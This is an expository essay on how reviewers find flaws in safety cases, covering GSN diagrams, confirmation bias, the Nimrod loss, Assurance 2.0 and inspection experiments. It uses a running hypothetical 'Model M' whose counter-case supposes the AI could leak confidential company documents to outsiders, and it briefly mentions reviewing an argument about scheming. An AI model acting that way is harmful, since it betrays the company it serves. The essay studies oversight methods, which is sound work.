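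The experiments left out most of a reviewer's other tasks. Most experiments gave participants both the hypotheses and the evidence. The captured man had taken a truth serum, so the analysts had no reason to wonder whether someone had recorded his answers wrongly. No participant had to search a written argument for a missing premise, a false figure or a test carried out under the wrong conditions. The experiments therefore provide no hit rates or false-alarm rates for such flaws.

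Reviewers given a matrix that the company has already completed would also have to check its labels. Participants in the 2024 layout experiment had no reason to doubt the labels "consistent" and "inconsistent". But Model M's safety team might label ten failures in a plain chat window as inconsistent with the hypothesis that M can complete a week-long project. The reviewer's main task would be to see that this label is wrong, because a capable model without tools could have failed all ten times.

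## What has been tested about safety cases and their review?

The experiments on ACH at least compared people who used the method with people who didn't. Research on safety cases has rarely got that far. It has produced a sensible procedure for reviewers, a count of the fallacies in three real arguments, a small experiment on understanding diagrams, and interviews with practitioners who mostly like the method. None of these studies gave reviewers the same flawed argument in GSN, CAE and prose and counted the flaws they found in each. (Hobbs's experiment on notation, which concerns confirmation bias, comes in the next section.)

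### How should a reviewer proceed?

The case for structure starts from the difficulty of reviewing assurance cases. The Safety-Critical Systems Club's *GSN Community Standard* (2021) reports that people who regularly review them struggle to work out what the argument is. They have to do "industrial archaeology" to find it, and their first rounds of comments are often about presentation instead of content. *LLMs as Judges* (Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2025) notes that the safety case for an air traffic control system may exceed 500 pages and refer to nearly 400 other documents.

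Tim Kelly, one of the York researchers behind GSN, published a review procedure in 2007 that the GSN standard still uses. It has four steps, which become harder as the reviewer goes on:

1. Identify the argument, by finding its main claims, strategies, assumptions, context and evidence.
2. Check its form. Look for circular reasoning, claims with nothing under them, and evidence with no clear role.
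3. Check that the author has explained enough. If an inference or a term is unclear, ask for more before going further.
4. Criticize the argument. Ask whether the premises are strong enough to support the conclusion, and look for anything that counts against it.

A reviewer who can't complete a step should usually stop there, because an argument that is only badly explained can look weak at step 4. SCSC adds an audit of the evidence, in which the reviewer checks that each item exists and supports the claim above it. In the Model M example, the reviewer would count the survey forms during this audit and find only six "no" answers.

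For step 4, SCSC lists six qualities to check, and at least three of them would help with Model M. Relevance is whether the evidence bears on this particular claim. In SCSC's example, a claim about a new version of a program relies on tests of an old one, which is much like testing M without tools. Coverage is whether the argument deals with everything in its conclusion, and the company's argument doesn't deal with leaked documents. Robustness is how well the conclusion would hold up if the evidence changed. Seven of the 13 engineers said "no", so one changed answer would reverse the majority, and a reviewer checking robustness would have a good reason to ask for the survey forms.

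SCSC also distinguishes two ways of challenging an argument. A rebuttal is evidence for the opposite conclusion, such as a log of M finishing a week-long project. Undercutting means attacking the inference from the evidence to the conclusion. For example, someone driving at 80 miles an hour appears to be breaking the speed limit, but that inference fails if the road is private. In theory a reviewer can undercut any inductive step, so reviewers must judge when to stop.

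SCSC expects GSN to reduce step 1 to "minimal effort", and software may be able to do part of step 2. Step 4 remains hard in any notation. SCSC calls the search for counter-evidence one of the most difficult parts because it has no natural end and requires extensive knowledge of the subject. The main argument for diagrams is therefore that they save time early in the review. Reviewers might spend that time on criticism, or they might just finish sooner.

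Some of the work of reconstructing an argument from prose may be useful to reviewers, because it is much the same as mapping the argument. A finished diagram removes that work along with the tedium. Reviewers can also follow Kelly's four steps with a prose document, so a fair trial of GSN would have to give the procedure to both the group reading diagrams and the group reading prose.

### What mistakes do real safety arguments contain?

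In 2006, Greenwell and colleagues searched three real safety arguments for fallacies, or errors of reasoning. *Formal Assurance Arguments* (Graydon, 2015) lists the team's findings, which total 45 fallacies of seven kinds. The examples in the table are invented to show what each kind might look like in an argument about Model M.

| Kind of fallacy | Number found | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
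| Using the wrong reasons | 16 | Tests in a chat window support a claim about M with tools |
| Ambiguous language | 10 | "Unaided" means "without human help" in the claim but "without tools" in the test report |
| Omitting key evidence | 5 | The company leaves out a trial in which M finished a project |
| Red herring | 5 | The argument mentions that staff enjoy using M |
| Hasty generalization | 4 | M failed ten projects, so it would fail any project of that length |
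| Drawing the wrong conclusion | 3 | M is slow at long projects, so it cannot do them |
| Fallacy of composition | 2 | One copy of M is harmless, so a hundred copies working together are harmless |

More than a third of the fallacies involved reasons that did not suit the claim. Structured formats may help reviewers spot this mismatch because they put each claim next to its support. Ambiguity was the next most common fallacy, and a diagram could easily hide it. If the word "unaided" appears in both the claim box and the support box but with different meanings, the two still seem to match, and the argument satisfies Thomason's Rabbit Rule, which checks that the same terms recur.

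The table counts the flaws reviewers found, and they may have missed others. Graydon reports that when two reviewers looked for fallacies in this research, each overlooked some that the other had flagged. He doesn't think anyone should expect perfect agreement, because a single bad step may fit the definitions of several fallacies. But if both reviewers' objections were sound, each had missed real flaws.

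Overlap between two reviewers can also provide a rough estimate of how many flaws both have missed. Suppose one reviewer finds 20 flaws and another finds 15, with 10 in common. The first reviewer has found 10 of the second reviewer's 15, or two-thirds. If that reviewer finds two-thirds of all the flaws, there are about 30 in total:

20 × 15 ÷ 10 = 30

Together the two reviewers have found 25 flaws, so about five remain. Ecologists use the same method to estimate how many fish are in a lake. It assumes that the reviewers work independently and that all flaws are equally easy to find. In practice, both reviewers will tend to find the obvious flaws, which makes the estimate too low. False alarms that only one reviewer raises make it too high. Anyone who commissions two separate reviews of a safety argument can make this estimate at no extra cost.

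Experimenters can use Greenwell and colleagues' counts to decide which flaws to plant. A trial in which most of the flaws were mismatches between evidence and claim would be fairly realistic, at least for conventional engineering, but it should include plenty of ambiguity too. The counts don't show whether the reviewers would have found more or fewer flaws if the arguments had been in another format.

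### Could software find the flaws instead?

Some researchers want to translate safety arguments into formal logic so that software can check the reasoning. Graydon surveyed 20 papers that proposed some kind of formal notation for safety, security or similar arguments. Six claimed or implied that automatic checking would justify more confidence in an argument's conclusions. None offered substantial evidence for this.

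Software of this kind can detect formal fallacies, which are errors that remain visible when meaningless symbols replace all the terms, such as using an argument's conclusion as one of its premises. Informal fallacies depend on what the words mean. In Graydon's example, a program takes as premises that the Desert Bank is a bank and that banks are next to rivers, and concludes that the Desert Bank is next to a river. The logic is valid, but the program cannot detect that "bank" has two meanings.

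Only one of the 20 papers tried to show that safety arguments contain the kinds of errors software could catch, and it cited work by Greenwell and colleagues. Graydon points out that none of the seven kinds of fallacy they found is strictly formal. Translating an argument into logic might just move these errors into the premises. For example, Model M's safety team could enter the rule "if a model fails ten projects in a chat window, it cannot complete such a project", and a proof checker would accept it.

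In Graydon's view, Rushby was the only person surveyed who openly acknowledged that the benefits were a hypothesis that needed testing. Rushby hoped software could take over the logical checks and leave expert reviewers more time for the parts that need judgment. Whether this would save much time depends on how often authors commit formal fallacies and how often reviewers miss them. Graydon found no good evidence on either.

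Other software calculates how much confidence a reviewer should have in a safety argument. Graydon and Holloway (2016), in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, examined 12 methods for doing this. The researchers who proposed them had usually worked through one example that gave a reasonable answer, instead of running an experiment or checking past cases. Graydon and Holloway found examples in which nine of the 12 methods gave implausible answers, so a calculated figure is not a reliable substitute for reading the argument.

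Language models can deal with the meaning of an argument as well as its form, so Graydon's objection to logic software doesn't rule them out. Yu and colleagues had four models review assurance cases in GSN and concluded that human reviewers were still necessary, partly because the models sometimes made things up or gave advice too general to be useful. The models tested, which included GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-R1, are now far behind the best available, so this conclusion may be out of date. The scoring is a more lasting problem, because a review could do well on all three measures (coherence, usefulness and informativeness) while missing the argument's worst flaw.

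### Do diagrams help people understand safety documents?

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Understanding of Safety Compliance Needs with Models* (de la Vara, Marín and colleagues, 2017) reports an experiment at Carlos III University of Madrid that compared diagrams with text. The experimenters tested 16 third-year computing students on excerpts from two safety standards, one for aircraft software and one for railway software. Each student read one excerpt as text and the other as a diagram of boxes and links. The order and the pairing of excerpt and format were randomly assigned.

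The students answered seven questions about each excerpt, which required them to identify 11 compliance needs, such as activities that a company has to carry out. The experimenters combined two figures into one score. Precision (P) is the share of a student's answers that are right, and recall (R) is the share of the 11 needs that the student identified:

F = 2 × P × R ÷ (P + R)

For example, a student who gave ten answers, eight of them right, would have a precision of 80 per cent, a recall of 73 per cent and a score of 0.76. Precision is the share of the student's answers that were right, so wrong answers lower it. Recall is the share of all the right answers that the student found.

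The average score was 17 per cent higher with diagrams than with text, and the median was 30 per cent higher. Students' scores per minute were 15 per cent higher with diagrams. None of these differences was statistically significant. A score gap this large would appear about one time in ten even if diagrams made no difference (p = 0.096).

The experiment had so few students that it could easily have missed a real benefit. With 16 people each trying both formats, it had an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference only if the average difference was at least about three-quarters of the standard deviation of those differences. The results are compatible with diagrams being considerably better than text or making no difference. In an earlier pilot study by the same team, students were 24 per cent less efficient with diagrams, but de la Vara and colleagues suspect that flaws in the pilot's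 design caused this.

None of the 16 students disagreed that the diagrams helped them understand how concepts were related, but seven disagreed that the diagrams were easy to understand. Text seemed to work better for explaining when a requirement applies. If the same is true of safety cases, that is a drawback of diagrams, because scope mismatches often lie in the conditions under which a claim holds.

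De la Vara and colleagues took their excerpts from standards, which set out what a company must do. A safety case argues that a system is safe, but the students had no argument to assess. The excerpts were also supposed to be correct. A student could correctly report that a standard requires a test plan without having to notice that a test plan is inadequate. Dwyer's comprehension test, in which maps made no difference, was closer to a reviewer's task because it used arguments.

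Some readers may do better without diagrams. Heavner and Holloway (2017) proposed two text-based notations for assurance arguments, partly for readers who are less comfortable with graphics. A trial comparing GSN diagrams with ordinary prose should include a text-based notation as a third format, to show whether the diagrams themselves make a difference.

### What do practitioners think?

In *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018), Cheng, Goodrum and colleagues interviewed nine people with six to 25 years of experience in safety-critical work. Two were assessors at a US federal agency that certifies products, and the others were developers, safety analysts and researchers. Most of the nine also rated the benefits and difficulties of safety cases from 1 to 5.

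Seven of the nine said that the clear structure helped developers and assessors communicate. This benefit tied for the highest average rating, 3.86, with helping a development team think rigorously about safety. One safety analyst described how writing down an argument makes authors notice gaps in their own reasoning: "Oh. That's the assumption. But do we have evidence that it is true?" An outside reviewer may never see the gaps that an author fixes this way.

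One of the assessors said that safety cases make it easier to tell a manufacturer exactly what is wrong. This helps reviewers after they have found a flaw. A reviewer of Model M could point to the inference under Claim 3 instead of writing a page about the company's general approach to testing, and the company would be less likely to misunderstand the objection. The other assessor found the graphs easy to understand at a high level.

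The most serious difficulty, according to the ratings, was navigating large safety cases, especially graphical ones. The small trees in textbooks and experiments may therefore make diagrams look better than they are. Five of the nine recommended combining diagrams with text and tables. Some also worried that manufacturers could leave out aspects of safety, because a safety case lets them choose what to argue.

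These interviews show what practitioners like and dislike. They can't show that reviewers find more flaws, because people often don't know what they have missed. Cheng and colleagues invited 45 people, and the sample may also lean towards enthusiasts because those with little interest in safety cases had less reason to accept.

A 71-page report for NASA addressed the question of effectiveness more directly. Rinehart, Knight and Rowanhill (2017), in *Understanding what it means for assurance cases to "work"*, drew on published work and interviews. According to Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, in *Safety Cases*, the report identifies seven claims about what assurance cases achieve:

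- They succeed where they are suitable.
- They are more comprehensive than conventional methods alone.
- They allocate responsibility better.
- They organize information more effectively.
- They meet the challenges of certifying modern systems.
- They offer an efficient route to certification.
- They provide a practical way to establish due diligence.

None of these is a claim that reviewers find more flaws. Organizing information comes closest, since a reviewer has to find the evidence before criticizing it. Efficiency and due diligence could even lead reviewers to miss flaws. A company might get its certificate sooner because a well-organized document led the reviewer to ask fewer questions and leave out some they should have asked.

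### What would better evidence look like?

Around 2020, Habli and colleagues concluded that the empirical evidence for the value of safety cases was weak. They noted that Rinehart and colleagues had relied entirely on interviews and a literature with very little systematic empirical work. They considered accounts of successful projects little more than detailed anecdotes. Habli and colleagues work at York, where GSN originated, so they had no obvious reason to play down the evidence in its favour.

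Habli and colleagues also warned against concluding that safety cases don't work. Few safety cases are public, companies often can't share their data, and research on them is slow and hard to fund. Other approaches to safety mostly lack good evidence too. They therefore think researchers should ask whether and when safety cases are better than the alternatives, instead of whether they work at all.

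Habli and colleagues disagree with Graydon about how to study whether safety cases work. In 2020, Graydon proposed a template for hypotheses to test, in which a certain kind of argument gives a certain person more of some benefit than an alternative would. Habli and colleagues object that the template leaves out the type of system and the setting, which may matter more than the form of the argument. They also doubt that any company would pay to assure the same system twice. They would rather have researchers first explain, step by step, how a safety case is supposed to make a system safer, and then observe real projects to see where the explanation fails.

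Their example is a study of aircraft software in which some projects would use a GSN safety case, some a table of hazards and some the documents that DO-178C requires. Researchers would first assess the engineers' understanding of how software failures contribute to hazards, and then count safety incidents over five years of operation. Habli and colleagues suggest that a clearer and more rigorous argument might make very little difference for a familiar wheel-braking system but reduce incidents for an uncrewed aircraft that taxis by itself. If this hypothesis is correct, studies of familiar machines would underestimate how much structure helps with novel systems such as AI models.

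Their objection about cost is convincing for a five-year study of accidents, but much less so for a trial of reviewing. The experimenters would only have to write the same argument in two formats, not build or assure anything twice. The point about context does apply to such a trial, and is another reason to use several arguments about different kinds of system.

Graydon's 2015 survey had already outlined experiments on this smaller scale to test formal logic. In one, some volunteers would look only for informal fallacies and others for formal ones too, and the experimenters would measure the time taken and count the formal fallacies missed. In another, people with the backgrounds of real readers, such as managers and mechanical engineers, would read an argument in either logical notation or ordinary language, and the experimenters would compare their speed and comprehension. Researchers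 could adapt both designs to compare diagrams with prose.

Graydon also wanted to test whether a notation helps assessors judge if the evidence is good enough. Many people think GSN and CAE make this easier, because an assessor can follow the lines from an item of evidence to every claim that depends on it. Since nobody would know the right answer for a real system, Graydon suggested measuring how closely assessors agree. If their judgments differ widely, at least some must be wrong. But if a diagram of the Model M argument led every assessor to overlook the missing tools, they would agree perfectly and all be wrong. Planting the flaws avoids this problem because the experimenters know what the assessors should find.

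## Do safety cases encourage confirmation bias, and can the format correct it?

Some critics think a safety case can make reviewing worse. The best known is Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT. Leveson (2011), in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation*, argued that people who set out to show that a system is safe will concentrate on evidence that it is. The charge has four steps:

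1. An author whose job is to show that a system is safe looks mainly for evidence that it is.
2. The finished document presents that evidence and little else.
3. The reviewer starts from the author's argument instead of asking how the system could fail.
4. Neither of them notices what is missing.

In *NYTimes* (2014), a thread on the System Safety mailing list, Andrew Rae summarized the concern that a regulator reviewing a safety case falls into the mindset of the people presenting the evidence when it should act as their adversary.

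Leveson's alternative is to try to show that the system is unsafe. A reviewer of Model M would then start by asking how M could harm the company, rather than whether M can complete a week-long project, and would probably think of leaked documents within minutes.

### What went wrong with the Nimrod?

The standard example is the Nimrod, the British reconnaissance aircraft lost over Afghanistan in 2006 with all 14 people on board. Fuel, most likely overflow from mid-air refuelling, touched a very hot pipe and caught fire in a part of the fuselage the crew could not reach.

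A recent safety case had concluded that the aircraft was safe. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, carried out the first two phases, and a Ministry of Defence project team carried out the third. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser. The work took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to the official report, as quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*.

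Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230* reproduces the official report's summary of how the review failed. BAE Systems had left 40 per cent of the hazards "Open" and 30 per cent "Unclassified". Hazard H73, the fire risk from the hot pipe, was both. At handover meetings in 2004, BAE Systems gave the impression that it had finished the job and deliberately withheld how many hazards were still open. The project team failed to read the company's reports carefully and later rated H73 "Tolerable". QinetiQ signed off the work without reading any of the reports.

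Haddon-Cave (2017), the judge who led the inquiry, adds in the speech *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* that the sign-off took place during a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon. Nobody who flew or maintained the aircraft had helped to write the safety case, and very few of them knew it existed.

The Nimrod inquiry supports Leveson's account of how people write safety cases fairly well. It found a widespread assumption that the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years, and people who assume that have little reason to look for trouble. But the assumption came from the aircraft's record, so the people who wrote its safety case might have been just as complacent with a checklist.

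The example is much weaker support for her account of reviewers. The safety case did omit some things, such as the lack of any fire suppression system in that part of the aircraft. But H73 was on the list, marked "Open", and a reviewer who read the reports could have found it. QinetiQ's staff can't have picked up the safety case author's view of the aircraft from reports they hadn't read. The Nimrod case is better evidence of negligence and concealment than of how a safety case affects a careful reader.

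### Do authors look mainly for support?

People who write safety cases don't really deny that they begin with a conclusion in mind. In *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, another thread on the mailing list, White (2014) accepted that authors set out to argue that a system is safe, and wondered whether anyone would start without expecting to succeed. White defended this by saying that an author can claim only what the evidence supports. This limits exaggeration, but it doesn't make anyone search for contrary evidence. Model M's safety team could honestly report its ten failed tests and never ask whether M could leak documents.

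Chris Hobbs, who works on safety cases at the software company BlackBerry QNX, ran an experiment to test whether the choice of notation influences the structure of a safety argument (*Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, 2015). In *Experience with Assurance Case Preparation* (2019), Hobbs cites the result as "some evidence" that Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) leads to confirmation bias, and explains that an analyst using GSN sets out to find an argument that the system is safe.

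Even if Hobbs is right, the experiment concerns what authors write and doesn't measure what reviewers miss. A notation could also change the structure of an argument without making it more one-sided, for example by leading authors to divide claims more finely. And comparing notations can't test Leveson's main complaint, that authors are told to argue for safety, because they can be told to do so whatever notation they use.

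Between 2010 and 2016, Hobbs's company, QNX, prepared six safety cases for its operating system, each in GSN and also as a network of linked probabilities. All six satisfied the auditors. For the 2018 safety case, QNX kept the notation but changed the instruction, asking its engineers to record every doubt they had about the system's safety and then try to eliminate it. This method is called eliminative argumentation.

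The engineers found more than twenty problems that earlier safety cases had missed. For example, QNX's programmers had to publish the results of an automatic check whenever they submitted code for review. In earlier years they had said they followed this rule. When asked whether they could think of a time they hadn't, some said they did not always publish new results after revising the code. This had bothered them for a while, but it had never seemed serious enough to report.

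This is one company's account of its own work, with no comparison group. Some of the problems may have been new, and the engineers had eight years of practice by then. But QNX used GSN both before and after, so GSN alone can't explain why the earlier safety cases missed these problems. The result fits Leveson's advice to reverse the question better than it fits Hobbs's suspicion of the notation. The result also depended on asking people who already knew about the problems, which a reviewer with only the document can't do.

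### Do reviewers believe what they expect to be true?

The closest laboratory evidence about reviewers concerns belief bias, the tendency to accept an argument because its conclusion is believable. Evans, Barston and Pollard (1983), in *On the Conflict Between Logic and Belief in Syllogistic Reasoning*, asked students whether the conclusions of short arguments followed from their premises. One argument was that no addictive things are inexpensive and some cigarettes are inexpensive, so some addictive things are not cigarettes. The conclusion is true, but it doesn't follow, because the premises could still be true if cigarettes were the only addictive things.

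The table gives the share of arguments that students accepted, averaged over three experiments.

| | Believable conclusion | Unbelievable conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Valid argument | 89% | 56% |
| Invalid argument | 71% | 10% |

When students believed the conclusion, they rejected 29 per cent of invalid arguments and 11 per cent of valid ones. When they didn't believe it, they rejected 90 per cent of invalid arguments and 44 per cent of valid ones. These rates give a d', a measure of how well students told invalid arguments from valid ones, of about 0.67 with belief and 1.43 without it. Disbelief therefore seems to have made students better at telling the two apart as well as more suspicious.

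Later researchers disagreed about the gain in accuracy. Dube, Rotello and Heit (2010), in *Assessing the Belief Bias Effect With ROCs*, collected confidence ratings, which can be used to test the assumptions behind d'. They concluded that belief affected only how readily people accepted a conclusion. Trippas, Handley and Verde (2013), in *The SDT Model of Belief Bias*, found that belief also affected accuracy for complex arguments, but not simple ones. Safety arguments are complex but mostly inductive, so it isn't clear that this finding carries over.

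The large effect on acceptance is worrying on its own, because a safety reviewer who already thinks Model M is harmless will probably accept the step from ten failures to "cannot" too easily. A clearer layout might weaken the effect. The students read short prose passages that mixed the premises with other sentences, so the results don't show whether listing each premise separately would have helped them.

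But the students in these experiments already had opinions about cigarettes, so the results don't show that reviewers get their beliefs from the author. To test Leveson's claim, an experimenter would have to give reviewers the same facts about a system, show only some of them the developer's argument, and ask them all how the system might fail.

Experience from real reviews is ambiguous. Haddon-Cave quotes a former railway inspector who told the inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash that auditors tended to "chase paper trails" and seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate. The inspector thought that auditors might lack the skill to do more or believe their job was only to check compliance. Auditors could fall short for either reason without having adopted the operator's point of view.

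Peter Ladkin, a computer scientist at Bielefeld University, doubted that safety cases had any special effect on reviewers. In civil aviation, designated engineering representatives approve designs for the American regulator, though many of them work for manufacturers. Ladkin asked on the mailing list why, if confirmation bias was such a big problem, these engineers didn't suffer badly from it. They may, but nobody in the exchange had measured it. In *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, Ladkin (2014) also reported that good assessors worked in much the same way with and without safety cases, and that some companies submitted the same arguments about the same equipment under both systems. This is one person's impression, but if it is right, abolishing safety cases would not remove the bias.

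### Is "confirmation bias" the right name?

Ladkin also objected to the term, which he wanted to keep for a loop in which people believe something, act as if it were true, experience the world as if it were true, and end up believing it more. His example was a local vicar who races to church on a bicycle with poor brakes, across a road where drivers speed. The vicar has never met a car while crossing, and keeps riding this way.

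Leveson (2014) replied in *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias* that this was not the definition in the psychology literature and that Ladkin appeared to have made it up. She was right about how psychologists use the term. The experimenters who tested ACH, for instance, used it for the way people rate new evidence.

Ladkin's stronger claim was that people who reach the truth can hardly be accused of bias. That standard doesn't help reviewers, who have to judge an argument before they know whether its conclusion is true and may not find out for a long time. The last of the design flaws that contributed to the Nimrod fire dated from about 1989, and the aircraft flew for another 17 years before it caught fire.

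There was less disagreement about what happens in practice. Ladkin accepted that people sometimes believe a safety case because it is long and because honest people worked hard on it, and called this "a bias worthy of a name". He pointed out that when an argument runs to hundreds of pages and reviewers can't follow half of it, accepting it is close to an act of faith. A reviewer of a very long risk report could easily be in that position.

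### Would prose be any better?

If the bias comes from wanting a particular conclusion, a developer who writes in prose will have it too. Model M's safety team left the leaked documents out of its original paragraph, before anyone turned the paragraph into a tree. Leveson's argument is a reason to be wary of any document whose author has to defend the system, including most AI developers' risk reports.

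Wilkinson, who helped develop the safety case regime for North Sea oil and gas, similarly argues in *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper* that detailed safety rules share a weakness with safety cases. It is difficult to provide evidence that a system is safe, and rules in effect promise that anyone who follows them will be safe. He accepts Leveson's point about confirmation bias but objects that she relies too heavily on the Nimrod and gives no source for her claim that accident rates are much higher in some industries that use safety cases.

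Wilkinson's remedy for confirmation bias is a capable regulator that challenges every safety case rigorously. He says Britain and Australia stress this for that reason. The advice is sensible, but it relies on reviewers to resist the author's argument, and Leveson doubts that they will. The Nimrod's safety case was flawed even though the project had an independent adviser.

Hawkins blames poor practice and thinks existing notations are good enough. In his method, authors stop after adding each layer of claims, look for possible challenges to it, and deal with them before adding the next layer. They investigate the top claim rather than assume it. QNX's experience supports Hawkins, since its engineers found the problems without giving up GSN. But Hawkins illustrates the method with an insulin pump and doesn't compare it with ordinary practice. Authors who want to finish the pump may also choose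 challenges they know they can answer.

Haddon-Cave warns that a GSN diagram can become a self-fulfilling prophecy, because the goal at the top is the conclusion its author hopes to reach. He has seen GSN drawings yards long and thinks people find "false comfort" in such complexity. He also passes on a warning from Tim Kelly, one of GSN's developers, that colourful, hyperlinked diagrams can dazzle their makers and viewers into overconfidence. These warnings come from experience rather than measurement, but the study of arguments for a border wall slightly supports them, since readers rated a scrambled map about as highly as the prose.

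Haddon-Cave nevertheless calls safety cases invaluable. He recommended keeping them but renaming them "Risk Cases", to remind authors that their job is to manage risk, not assume safety. Kelly and John McDermid, another York researcher, wanted authors to argue that "the risks are controlled" and to say where more work is needed. A new name will probably achieve little, because an author can be just as attached to the conclusion that the risks are controlled. Requiring authors to report weaknesses seems more useful. The UK government's *MASSC Issue 3*, a guide to safety cases for military aircraft, tells the people responsible for an aircraft to list the safety measures they consider weak and explain why they can accept the risk.

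### How does Assurance 2.0 build in the challenge?

*Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) proposes a stricter kind of assurance case. It considers confirmation bias a natural concern because the people writing the case are arguing in support of the system. Good outside reviewers help, but they usually see the case only occasionally and near the end. Assurance 2.0 therefore requires the writers to challenge their argument as they write it.

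It first requires that, wherever possible, the lower claims in each step guarantee the claim above them instead of just making it likely. This usually means adding a condition and finding evidence for it. In the Model M argument, the unstated assumption that there are no other routes to harm would become a claim that needs evidence. If the authors can't make the lower claims guarantee the one above, they have to acknowledge the gap.

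Authors also record defeaters, along with what they did about each one. They may show that a doubt was mistaken, or change the system or the argument to deal with it. Some doubts can remain, as long as the authors have consciously accepted them. A reviewer can then see which doubts the company considered, check its answers and look for doubts that aren't on the list. But a long list of answered doubts may give the impression that nobody could think of another.

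Bloomfield and Rushby also recommend building a counter-case, a structured argument for the opposite conclusion. For Model M, it might look like this:

- **Counter-claim:** Model M is not safe to use inside the company.
  - **Claim:** M could send confidential documents to an outsider in a minute or two.
    - *Evidence:* M has access to the web and to the company's files.
  - **Claim:** M may be able to complete a week-long project when it has tools.
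    - *Evidence:* M had no tools in any of the ten tests.
    - *Evidence:* 7 of the 13 engineers who know M best think that it could.

A counter-case can be useful even if it fails. The company might answer this one by cutting off M's web access and repeating the tests with tools, which would make the system safer. The person writing the counter-case also has a motive to count the survey forms again and to think of ways harm could happen quickly.

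If Model M's safety team writes the counter-case shortly before the deadline, it may produce a weak one and then refute it, making the original argument look stronger than it is. An outside reviewer would have less reason to go easy on the company. A reviewer's counter-case would also be close to what Leveson wanted, and it would set out the reasoning for the company to answer.

### Would the evidence look the same if the claim were false?

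Finally, Assurance 2.0 asks authors to compare how likely their evidence would be if the claim were true and if it were false. Bloomfield and Rushby describe several ways to express the difference, including a popular measure by Kemeny and Oppenheim:

(P(e | c) − P(e | not c)) ÷ (P(e | c) + P(e | not c))

Here P(e | c) is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, and P(e | not c) is the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. The result is close to 1 for strong evidence for the claim, close to 0 for evidence that is about equally likely either way, and negative for evidence against the claim.

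If M cannot complete a week-long project, it is certain to fail all ten. Suppose a version of M that can complete such projects with tools would still have a 90 per cent chance of failing all ten in a plain chat window. The ten failures then score (1 − 0.9) ÷ (1 + 0.9) ≈ 0.05, so they are almost no evidence that M lacks the ability. If the test instead provided tools, and a capable version of M could complete one project in four, that version would have only about a 5.6 per cent chance of failing all ten, and the same failures would score about 0.89.

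Bloomfield and Rushby apply the measure to evidence that a method of judging software tests worked well on the software's previous version. If the requirements have since changed, this evidence is no guide to how the method handles the new ones, so without further information the evidence scores zero.

This measure accounts for how strongly each item of evidence favours one side, which the count of inconsistencies in ACH does not. Bloomfield and Rushby don't usually recommend putting numbers on it, and think rough ratings such as "low" and "high" are enough to prompt the right question. Its weakness is that somebody has to estimate how likely the evidence would be if the claim were false. An author who is sure that M is harmless might put the chance of ten failures by a capable model at 10 per cent instead of 90, but the reviewer would at least have a specific estimate to dispute.

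### Has anyone tested these remedies?

Apparently nobody has run a controlled test of whether Assurance 2.0 reduces confirmation bias in authors or reviewers. Bloomfield and Rushby support Assurance 2.0 with philosophical arguments and worked examples, and outside reviewers have since applied it to Google DeepMind's argument about scheming. QNX's results come closest to a test of recorded doubts, but they concern authors rather than reviewers and lack a comparison group. The experiments on ACH are a reason for caution. People using ACH also compare their evidence with rival explanations, and it did not reduce the bias of experienced analysts.

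A planted-flaw trial could test the idea on reviewers. All of them would receive the same flawed safety case, but only some would also receive a counter-case, and the experimenters would record hits and false alarms. They should plant some flaws that the counter-case mentions and others that it doesn't, because reviewers could find the mentioned flaws by copying from the counter-case. Reviewers with a counter-case might find fewer of the unmentioned flaws than reviewers without one, if they assumed that its author had already looked for them.

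## Does telling reviewers what to look for work better than changing the format?

Reviewers can also get help without any change to the document, such as a list of questions, a role to adopt while reading or a set of doubts to check. Software engineers have tested question lists and roles since the 1990s, often with planted defects and sometimes with professional programmers, so the evidence is more direct than any on diagrams. Plain checklists have mostly made little difference, while giving each reader a role and a task has often but not always helped.

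### Checklists and roles in software inspection

In a software inspection, several people separately read a program or design and write down its defects, then usually meet to merge their lists. They find few new defects at the meeting, so the result depends mainly on how they read. Some inspectors read "ad hoc", with no instructions on how to do it. Others get a checklist of questions, such as whether every variable has a value before the program uses it.

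*An Empirical Comparative Study of Checklist based and Ad Hoc Code Reading* (2009) found no significant difference in defects found, effort or false positives between reviewers who used a checklist and ad hoc readers, who had no instructions. It also cites two experiments on requirements documents, which state what a program must do. In both, checklist readers found no more defects than ad hoc readers.

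*An Internally Replicated Quasi-experimental Comparison of Checklist and Perspective-based Reading* (Laitenberger, El Emam and Harbich, 1999) suggests four reasons why checklists disappoint. They are usually based on past defects, so readers may overlook kinds of defect that nobody has caught before. They are often long and seldom explain how to answer their questions. Readers don't have to write down how they reached an answer, so nobody can repeat the check. Every reader also has to check everything and can get lost in detail.

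Perspective-based reading is designed to avoid these problems. Each reader takes the role of someone who uses the document and follows a written scenario. The scenario contains a description of that person's concerns, instructions for extracting the relevant information, and a few questions to answer from that information. At the German company Bosch Telecom, one reader acted as a tester and invented test cases for each part of a program, worked through the code by hand, and compared the results with the specification. Another acted as a code analyst and wrote a description of what each part did, then compared it with the specification.

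Laitenberger and colleagues tested this on 60 Bosch developers in three runs of 20. Each developer inspected one piece of code with a one-page checklist of 27 questions and a different piece in the role of either tester or analyst. An experienced colleague had planted typical defects in the code. The experimenters then paired each tester with an analyst and counted the defects that at least one of them had found.

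| Run | Extra defects found with roles | Average reading time, checklist | Average reading time, role |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 13 percentage points | 115 minutes | 146 minutes |
| Second | 9 percentage points | 119 minutes | 133 minutes |
| Third | 15 percentage points | 168 minutes | 151 minutes |

(The percentage points are calculated from the published effect sizes and standard deviations.)

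In all three of Laitenberger and colleagues' runs, reviewers found more defects with roles. The average effect size was large (1.08), although the difference in the second run was not statistically significant by the usual standard. The whole inspection, including the meeting, also took less time per defect with roles (an effect size of 0.84).

The experiment was not fully randomized because work schedules decided who was in which training group, although every group used both methods and the experimenters randomized the order. They also didn't report false alarms. If a company introduced roles, its staff might go back to checklists, since 34 of the 60 developers found the checklist easiest to use and only 11 chose the role.

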